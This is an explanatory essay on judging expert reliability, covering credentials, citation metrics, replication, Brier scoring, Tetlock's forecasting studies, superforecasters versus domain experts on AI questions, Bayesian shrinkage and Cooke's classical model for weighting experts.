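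Other philosophers have replied that Ballantyne is too strict, or strict about the wrong thing. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers have relevant skills more often than most philosophers admit, but nearly always lack a sense of whom to take seriously and how cautiously to dissent, which people acquire through long experience in a field. This is close to the argument that scientists learn what not to read from years among other scientists. The worry is fair for the forecaster too, although a good record over 200 questions is some evidence that the forecaster has learned whom to listen to. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) argues for a more charitable view of trespassers, along with better public education to help people tell correct information from false.

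Ballantyne also accepts that people probably have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and recommends that they do it with a colleague from the other field who can check their ideas. A model should therefore give more attention to an outsider who has published with insiders, or whose argument insiders have examined and answered, than to one who has only given interviews.

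It also matters whether the outsider is passing on the other field's findings or rejecting them. If a chemist quotes a market analyst's price forecast, the model can go directly to the analyst. But if the chemist says the market analysts are all wrong, that claim needs evidence about prices, which a chemistry prize doesn't provide.

### Publications, citations and the h-index

Journals grant publication after an editor and usually two or three reviewers have read the paper, whereas citations accumulate as other authors mention it. The h-index combines publications and citations. If a researcher has six papers with 50, 30, 12, 6, 5 and 2 citations, five of them have at least 5 citations each, but fewer than six have at least 6, so the h-index is 5. A colleague whose four papers have 900, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of only 3, with nearly nine times as many citations in total.

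The h-index can't exceed the square root of a person's total citations, because h papers with at least h citations each need at least h² citations. With 42 citations, Inoua could have had an h-index of at most 6. Smith's 54,000 would allow up to 232, though no real record is spread so evenly. Because citations accumulate, an h-index rises with age and practically never falls. It also counts papers that turned out to be wrong the same as papers that turned out to be right. If the first researcher's paper with 50 citations proves mistaken, the h-index stays at 5, though it would be 4 without that paper.

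Citations would still be a useful sign of accuracy if other scientists mostly cited work that holds up. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested this on 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, *Nature* and *Science*. Three large projects had repeated the papers' experiments. A result counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

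By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, while a typical paper in the psychology and economics journals received 3 to 10. The gap did not shrink after the failed replications were published. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read a sample of the later papers that cited the failed results, and only 12 per cent mentioned the failure.

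Nonreplicable papers received 153 more citations than replicable ones, not 153 times as many. According to the blog post *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the press release said that such papers "are cited 153 times more", which sounds like a multiple.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers apply lower standards to surprising results, which also attract more citations. They can't test this directly, but it is suggestive that researchers who bet on which results would hold up, before the replications were done, predicted the outcomes well. Specialists who looked could therefore see that many of these papers were weak, even though the citation counts didn't show it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* offers the more general explanation that scientists cite papers mainly because they help to persuade readers,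 not mainly because they are valid.

Later work and work in other fields complicate the picture:

- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published failure reduced citations by an average of 14 per cent over 14 years, and that the reduction grew with time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could observe only a few years after each project, which may be why they saw no change.
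- In economics, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, looked at critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Other authors hardly cited the comments, and the original papers lost no citations, even when the comment had found a substantial problem.
- *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations in psychology don't predict replicability in either direction.
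- In systems biology the relation is the reverse of the one that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that between 2013 and 2020 papers with reproducible models received 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30 per cent more. Reproducing a model, by running it again to get the published output, is an easier test than repeating an experiment on new people.

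The sign of the relation changes from field to field, so the 80 papers don't show that a highly cited result is probably false. But a citation count is no substitute for checking whether anyone has repeated the work. A model with a search tool can look for replications, published comments and retractions of the paper it is about to cite. This takes a little longer than looking up the author's h-index, but is much more likely to uncover a problem with the claim.

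### When to mention each signal

The table is for a model that has already found someone whose view is relevant to the question and has to decide which facts about that person the reader needs.

| Signal | What it certifies | When to mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree or licence | Specialists once judged that the holder had learned the field, or a regulator currently allows them to practise | When it is in the subject of the question and some of the other people with views on it have no such training |
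| Post and institution | An employer chose the person, often for past research | When the job gives the person relevant data or a stake in the answer |
| Honorary title | A committee admired work that the person had already done | When the honour was for work on this very question |
| Publication record | Journals accepted the person's papers and other authors referred to them | When a particular paper bears on the question; cite that paper and any attempt to replicate it, and leave out the h-index |

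## Scoring an expert's past predictions

Past predictions can show whether a chemistry professor or a forecaster is right more often about battery prices, if someone has written the predictions down and checked them. A chemistry degree can't show this, though it does distinguish the professor from a battery salesperson. Most records contain too few predictions for a reliable comparison, and people tend to remember the striking ones.

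### How a layperson can check a specialist

Goldman argues that a novice who lacks the expertise to make a prediction can still check it by waiting to see whether it comes true. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right presumably has a way of knowing that other people lack.

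A good track record can also come from luck, but Goldman points out that many expert questions are hard to get right by guessing. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among countless series that didn't. Yes-or-no forecasts are much easier to guess. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right. A record is therefore stronger evidence of skill when it is harder to match by guessing and when fewer people were trying.

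### Building the record

A model that wants to score someone's predictions can do it in six steps.

1. Collect all the person's predictions from a source that it picks in advance, such as everything on their website between 2020 and 2024. A search for the person's name mostly finds the famous predictions, which often became famous because of how they turned out.
2. Write down what would make each prediction true before looking up what happened. "Sodium batteries will be cheap" needs a price, a type of battery and a source for the figure.
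3. Note when the person made the prediction and when it falls due.
4. Score each prediction.
5. Work out what someone would have scored by quoting the past rate of such events, or by assuming that the current trend would continue.
6. Compare the person with others who answered the same questions at about the same time.

The dates matter because forecasting gets easier as the event approaches. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) analyzes two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency. On questions that stayed open for at least 12 weeks, average accuracy rose steadily as the end approached. Someone who forecasts only in the last week will therefore look better than an equally skilled person who forecasts three months ahead. Himmelstein and colleagues found that methods that account for timing and question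 difficulty measured skill better than the simpler methods common in earlier studies.

The last step is often impossible, since few experts have answered the same questions. Even ForecastBench, a well-designed test of AI forecasting, has this problem. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in an earlier tournament, but the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that every such adjustment adds uncertainty. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

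### A Brier score for five forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts about batteries, each next to how often similar things happened in the past.

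| Event | Forecaster | Past rate | Happened? | Forecaster's squared gap | Past rate's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average battery price falls this year | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lithium ends the year cheaper | 0.7 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A new factory opens on time | 0.8 | 0.4 | No | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A new tariff takes effect | 0.2 | 0.1 | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| A carmaker launches a sodium-ion model | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
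| **Average** | | | | **0.188** | **0.184** |

The forecaster was on the right side of 50 per cent four times out of five, yet did slightly worse than someone who only looked up past rates. Most of the penalty comes from the factory prediction, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an admirer left that prediction out, the forecaster would score 0.075 and the past rates 0.19. The forecaster would then look much better than the past rates, which is why the first step is to collect every prediction.

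The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q. On average the forecaster will score

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is smallest when q equals p, so a forecaster who knows the probability can't gain by exaggerating it. The second term depends only on the question, which is why people get better scores on easy questions. A forecaster who always says 75 per cent for events with a true probability of 95 per cent averages about 0.09, while one who correctly says 50 per cent for events that are truly 50-50 averages 0.25. Scores on different questions are hard to compare because the worse forecaster can get a much better score, as happens here.

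One way to allow for difficulty is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and which Himmelstein and colleagues adapted to forecasts. In its common form, the chance that person j answers question i correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. With a = 1, a person of skill 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. Fitting this takes many people and many shared questions. A language model that looks up one expert will rarely have them, but it can still compare that expert's score with what past rates would have earned.

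A related measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days when a forecaster says 70 per cent, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

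Published Brier scores also come on different scales. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports 0.53 for a random guesser and 0.14 for the best forecaster of the year. Its version adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no forecast. Huang, in *Track Records*, subtracts the squared gap from 1, so higher scores are better. A model comparing one person's 0.14 with another's 0.20 needs to check that both scores use the same scale.

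### How many forecasts a record needs

Suppose one expert is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. That is a large difference in skill, but it takes many predictions to see it. If each makes n independent yes-or-no calls, the standard error of the difference between their hit rates (its typical error from luck alone) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}$$

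A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors. For a gap of 0.10 to meet that threshold, each expert needs about 180 predictions. Even then, the observed gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching it, each expert needs about 360 predictions.

Two experts are much easier to compare if they answer the same questions, because a surprising year then lowers both their scores. If their successes have a correlation of 0.5, about 90 shared questions are as informative as 180 separate questions for each expert.

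The imaginary forecaster's 200 battery predictions aren't independent, so they are weaker evidence than this standard suggests. A collapse in the lithium price could settle dozens of them at once. The formula for correlated experts also applies to correlated questions. If the results of any two predictions have a correlation of just 0.05, 200 predictions provide as much information about the forecaster's hit rate as 18 independent ones. A model should therefore consider how varied the questions are as well as how many there are.

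This noise also affects professional tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question over the season. If the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93 per cent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won clearly, by about 20 points. A season of questions can therefore reveal a large difference in skill, but it can't distinguish a difference this small from no difference at all.

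### What Tetlock found

The best-known attempt to score experts systematically is Philip Tetlock's, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Over almost 20 years, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. According to the Jason Collins blog's post *Expert Political judgment*, a typical question gave three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above that. Experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was. This format prevented vague answers and allowed every prediction to be scored once the outcome was known.

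*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the main results as overconfidence, hindsight bias and difficulty in beating even simple statistical models. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (CNN Money, 2006) reports that the results were almost equally bad whether people had doctorates or bachelor's degrees, long or short experience, and access to classified information or none.

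Fame was the exception. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary that the better known and more often quoted experts were, the less reliable their guesses tended to be. This may be because of how journalists choose experts, rather than because fame makes people worse at forecasting. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock suggests that experts who want media attention do best to be strident and claim to know more than they do. If journalists choose confident people, and confident people are often overconfident, the experts in newspapers will be worse than average. Language models are particularly exposed to this problem because they learn names from text in which much-quoted people appear most.

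Tetlock and colleagues note that the study measured typical performance and didn't encourage people to do their best. There was no public contest, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. The study therefore doesn't prove that experts can't predict anything, though people often cite it as proof.

From 2011, the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which five research programmes forecast the same questions, more than 200 of them by 2013, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86 per cent of daily forecasts, and it beat the other teams by 40 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues attribute only about 10 per cent of their forecasters' advantage over the other programmes to finding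 better forecasters. Statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35 per cent over a plain average. Finding good forecasters helped, but the way the team combined their forecasts probably helped more.

The tournament could also show whether skill lasts. Each year the project took its top 2 per cent of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Some experts the project consulted had expected them to do much worse the next year, since part of any top score is luck. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which covers Tetlock's later book on superforecasters, gives the year-to-year correlation in accuracy as 0.65 and reports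 that about 70 per cent of the first year's superforecasters kept their place.

These figures are good evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but some of the superforecasters' success probably came from how they worked. With a correlation of 0.65, a person two standard deviations better than average in one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better in the next. Tetlock and colleagues say that the superforecasters as a group didn't slip back at all. The most likely reason is the elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* notes that their members shared more news and asked one another more questions than other groups did. Tetlock and colleagues also say they don't know how well the superforecasters would have done without the label. A model that cites one superforecaster working alone should estimate that person's accuracy as somewhat lower than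 the teams' (the usual correction is called shrinkage).

### When everyone follows the best record

Huang raises a different objection, which would hold even if everyone's complete record were public. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs, some more carefully than others. They also predict each toss, and everyone can see the scores.

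In one version, the scientists rate one another but form their beliefs from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt the opinions of those with the best records, and the most selective listen only to the top 5 per cent. The second group ended up less accurate. It was also worse at recognising its real experts, because everyone settled too early on the opinions of a few people who happened to do well at the start.

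Copying a forecaster's view can do harm when the people who copy it also produce the evidence. A language model might do this harm by giving the same forecaster's view to thousands of battery researchers, whereas someone who looks up a forecaster to decide whether to buy a battery does not. The model can reduce the risk by reporting the views of several good forecasters along with their reasons, so that researchers have something to disagree with.

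### Whether skill carries over to another field

Superforecasters earned their name on geopolitics, and a model may want to cite them on batteries or AI. Ballantyne's argument about trespassing suggests that it should be careful, since skills carry over best between similar situations. There is now a direct test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it scored the first 38 questions whose answers were known. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

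| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

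The experts did better on all four, though neither group did well. If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Saying 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. However, the four results are closer to one test than to four, because AI progressed faster than both groups expected, and a person who got the general pace wrong would have missed all of them.

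The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Four related questions are too few to show whether the AI experts knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or whether experts are just hopeful about the technology they work on.

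Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Forecasters with a good record in geopolitics therefore seem to be about as accurate on short-range questions in a new field as experts in that field. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extrapolating the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend either.

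Participants' short-range accuracy also gave the institute little information about long-range questions. Those who did well on the 38 questions held much the same views on the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly. A model therefore can't assume that the most accurate short-range forecaster has the best estimate for 2100.

#### What has happened since

The institute now runs a larger AI panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions every month. This panel underestimated AI too. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI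 Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this score was five problems out of 15 and that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks.

The panel's forecast for software tasks is harder to explain away. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

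Todd (2026) reviews many such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but also expected progress to be too slow, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important ones. On the economy, most forecasters expected little effect on employment and growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd is partly scoring his own forecasts, but he includes his misses, such as the 7 per cent chance he gave to that kind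 of mathematical result by the end of 2027.

A model should check the date of a track record before adjusting for a bias in it, because the forecasters may have since corrected the bias themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared people's views in spring 2026 with their views nine months earlier, and found that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the median expert expects this in 2030. If superforecasters have already corrected the bias in their 2022 forecasts, a model that raises their estimates of AI progress further would move them in the wrong direction.

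### One hit and one miss

A model will usually find a famous success or a famous mistake rather than a scored record. Neither proves much, as the examples of two well-known people in AI show.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work on neural networks, argued for decades that such networks would succeed, although most AI researchers disagreed. In 2012 he and two students entered one in the main image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. But Hinton hadn't given a date or a probability for his prediction, so it has no Brier score.

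In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, marks this as a miss under the heading "Radiologists obsolete" in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Radiologists are certainly not obsolete, but obsolescence goes beyond what Hinton claimed. He gave advice about training and predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists, with two possible deadlines. The grade depends on which of these claims and deadlines the grader picks, so a model should choose the test before it looks at the outcome.

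Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock and colleagues list "it will happen eventually" and "it almost happened" among the classic defences forecasters use when their predictions fail. A model can report Hinton's explanation, which may be right, but it should still count the five-year forecast as a miss, because a forecast that is allowed to be late by any amount can never be scored as wrong.

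Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is one of the best-known critics of large language models. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, would still make things up fluently. OpenAI released it three months later and acknowledged that it did. Marcus was right, but every earlier model of this kind had also made things up, so anyone who looked at the past rate would have predicted the same. In 2025 he was wrong about something much harder to predict, AI's success with open mathematical problems. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee that success, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

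Each of them has one success and one failure here. A hit rate of one in two has a standard error of 35 percentage points, so it is consistent with nearly any level of skill. A writer can make Hinton look wise by saying that he foresaw the rise of neural networks, or less wise by bringing up his failed prediction about radiologists. Both descriptions are true, but a model that uses either one as evidence of his judgment is relying on a sample chosen by whoever wrote its sources.

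Collections of famous predictions have the same problem on a larger scale. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts and marked only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. This is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, because the site by its own account logs the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The expert panel's quieter forecasts mostly erred in the opposite direction.

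Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on the context. If the event then happens, the squared gap between forecast and outcome could be as high as 0.81 or as low as 0.01, so the model would mostly be scoring its own guess about what the expert meant. It is better for the model to leave such claims out of the score and say how many it left out. If an expert made 40 predictions about batteries and 35 were too vague to check, the score should cover only the other five.

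### Experts with no record

Most experts have never published a scored forecast, and the professor of electrochemistry probably hasn't either. The lack of a score isn't evidence that the professor forecasts badly, since nobody has checked.

Himmelstein and colleagues call this the cold start problem, a term from systems that recommend films or products and have no data on new users. In their data, intelligence tests helped predict who would forecast well when little was known about past performance, but past accuracy predicted better as results accumulated. A language model can't give the professor an intelligence test, and guessing someone's intelligence from their writing or university would bring back the prestige effects that a track record is supposed to avoid.

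In another approach, known as Cooke's method, organisers ask experts questions from their own field to which the organisers already know the answers, and have the experts state how confident they are. This measures both knowledge and calibration in an afternoon, and it resembles the tests that Burgman and colleagues ran. A model can't run such a test itself, but it can look for results, which government agencies and research groups sometimes publish when they ask a panel of experts for estimates.

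The model can also look for predictions that people haven't recognized as predictions. Review articles often include claims about what a technology will achieve "within five years". If the professor wrote in 2018 that sodium-ion cells would reach a certain energy density by 2023, the model can check whether they did. Three or four such claims are too few to score, but they might show that the professor was consistently too hopeful or has never made a claim about prices. If the professor relies on a published cost model, that cost model's past estimates may provide a longer record than the professor's own predictions.

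Some AI systems now have better forecasting records than nearly all human experts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, though the human results date from 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. When no human has a record on battery prices, a model could therefore cite an AI forecasting system's probability alongside the professor's reasons.

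The system's record comes from ordinary questions, though, such as who will win an election. Alexander says researchers still need to find out how well this success carries over to other kinds of questions, including conditional ones. "What will sodium-ion batteries cost in 2030?" is fairly close to what these systems have practised on. Asking how much cheaper the batteries would be if governments dropped their tariffs is not close to that practice, and the system may have no more of a record on such a question than the professor.

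## Combining credentials and track record into one weight

A model can use a simple arithmetic rule to compare a professor's degree with a forecaster's past results. It uses credentials to estimate how often each person is right, then revises that estimate based on their track record. The longer and more relevant the record, the more weight it gets.

### Treating a credential as imaginary results

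Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions of one kind and is right with a fixed probability p, which nobody knows. A beta distribution is a curve over all the values p could have, from 0 to 1, and it is highest where p is most likely to be. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and its height at p is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

The average of a beta distribution with parameters a and b is a/(a+b). We can think of a and b as imaginary counts of the expert's past right and wrong answers. Starting with 13 right and 7 wrong gives an average of 0.65. Starting with 130 right and 70 wrong gives the same average but a much narrower curve, which represents more confidence.

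Now suppose the expert answers n real questions and gets k of them right. For any given p, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k(1−p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule tells the model to multiply the old curve by this, which produces another beta distribution with a+k right answers and b+n−k wrong ones. In other words, the model just adds the real answers to the imaginary ones. If s is the number of imaginary answers, a+b, and m is their average, the new estimate is

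$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}=\frac{s}{s+n}\,m+\frac{n}{s+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}$$

Credentials and track record can be combined by shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on few observations toward the average of a comparable group. If the credentials count as 20 imaginary answers, the track record gets 13 per cent of the weight after 3 real answers and 55 per cent after 24.

### A professor and a forecaster

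Suppose professor A starts at 13 right and 7 wrong, and forecaster B, who has no credentials, starts at 11 right and 9 wrong. These invented starting values give A a modest lead because training seems to help. For example, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training school did significantly better than its students on technical questions.

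| | A, professor | B, no credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13/20 = 0.65 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| After 3 calls | 1 right: 14/23 = 0.61 | 3 right: 14/23 = 0.61 |
| After 24 calls | 12 right: 25/44 = 0.57 | 20 right: 31/44 = 0.70 |

After three calls, B has been right every time and A only once, but their estimates are equal because three calls are just enough to cancel A's lead. After 24 calls, B is clearly ahead.

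Suppose A then answers yes to a new question and B answers no. Assume that the model had thought yes and no equally likely, that the experts' errors are independent, and that each expert is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. If the answer is yes, A is right and B is wrong, and if it is no, the reverse holds. The probability of yes is therefore

$$\frac{0.57\times0.30}{0.57\times0.30+0.43\times0.70}\approx0.36$$

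The model should favour B's answer without treating it as proven, because B will be wrong in more than a third of such disagreements. The probability that B is the more reliable forecaster is about 90 per cent, much higher than the probability that B is right this time. If A and B tended to go wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the probability of yes would fall to about 0.32, because the difference in skill would then explain more of their disagreements.

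### How much the starting values matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 24 calls the same.

| Change | A | B | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Both start at 10 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| A starts at 17 to 3 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A starts at 65 to 35 and B at 55 to 45 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B's calls were in another field and count a quarter each | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
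| Both records were in another field and count a quarter | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Confidence in the starting values can matter as much as the values. If both experts start with s imaginary answers and make the same number of calls, B overtakes A when B's lead in correct calls exceeds s times the gap between their starting values. With 20 imaginary answers and a gap of 0.10, B needs a lead of more than two. With 100 imaginary answers, B needs a lead of more than ten, so B's lead of eight isn't enough.

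The right value of s depends on how much people in the group differ in skill. The standard deviation of a beta distribution is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{s+1}}$$

A start of 13 to 7 implies that about two-thirds of professors have true hit rates between 0.55 and 0.75, while a start of 65 to 35 implies that most are within about 0.05 of the average. The academics DellaVigna and Pope tested were nearly equal in skill, which supports a high s and means it would take a long record to distinguish one from another.

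The discount of a quarter is also invented. Superforecasters did about as well as specialists on short-range questions outside geopolitics, so a model could discount such a record only slightly. For a question about 2100, it should give a short-range record almost no weight.

The same method works for correlated predictions. Suppose the imaginary battery forecaster got 140 of 200 predictions right, but those predictions are only as informative as 18 independent ones. The model should then add 12.6 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones to the starting count of 11 right and 9 wrong. This gives an estimate of 0.62, whereas counting all 200 would give 0.69. The model should also avoid counting a success twice. For example, if it raises a professor's starting value because of a prize, it should not also add the prediction that won the prize to the record.

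### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that uses credentials only to decide who joins a panel of experts. The experts then answer test questions from their own field, and only the results affect their weight. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) describes the method's use in a World Health Organization study of foodborne diseases. One test question asked what percentage of the food supply in South East Asian countries was rice.

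For each question, the expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one with even chances, and a high one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If these probabilities are right, the truth should fall into the four intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Let s₁ to s₄ be the actual shares over N questions, and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones. The organisers calculate

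$$T=2N\sum_{k=1}^{4}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

They then calculate the expert's *statistical accuracy*, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It falls fast as misses accumulate. Suppose there are ten questions and the truths fall evenly above and below the expert's middle values. An expert with two truths outside the low-to-high range scores 0.83, one with four scores 0.10, and one with six scores 0.002.

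A second score, informativeness, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight and usually give no weight to anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff that makes the combined answer do best on the test questions. They then take a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions.

Few experts do well on this test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three-quarters of 530 experts scored below 0.05 for accuracy. In the food study, only 4 of 72 experts scored above 0.05, but they were new to the method and took the test remotely. Sometimes nearly all the weight goes to junior participants. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered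 14 test questions, and two surgical residents (doctors still in specialist training) received 93 per cent of the weight.

Cooke illustrates the benefit in the magazine Resources with an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' median estimates averaged 533, according to the paper by Cooke and colleagues. Combining their whole distributions with equal weights gave a median of 286 and a 90 per cent range from 1 to 4,769. Weighting the experts by performance gave a median of 230 and a range from 60 to 350. Cooke chose this example because it shows the method working, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

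### The dispute over equal weights

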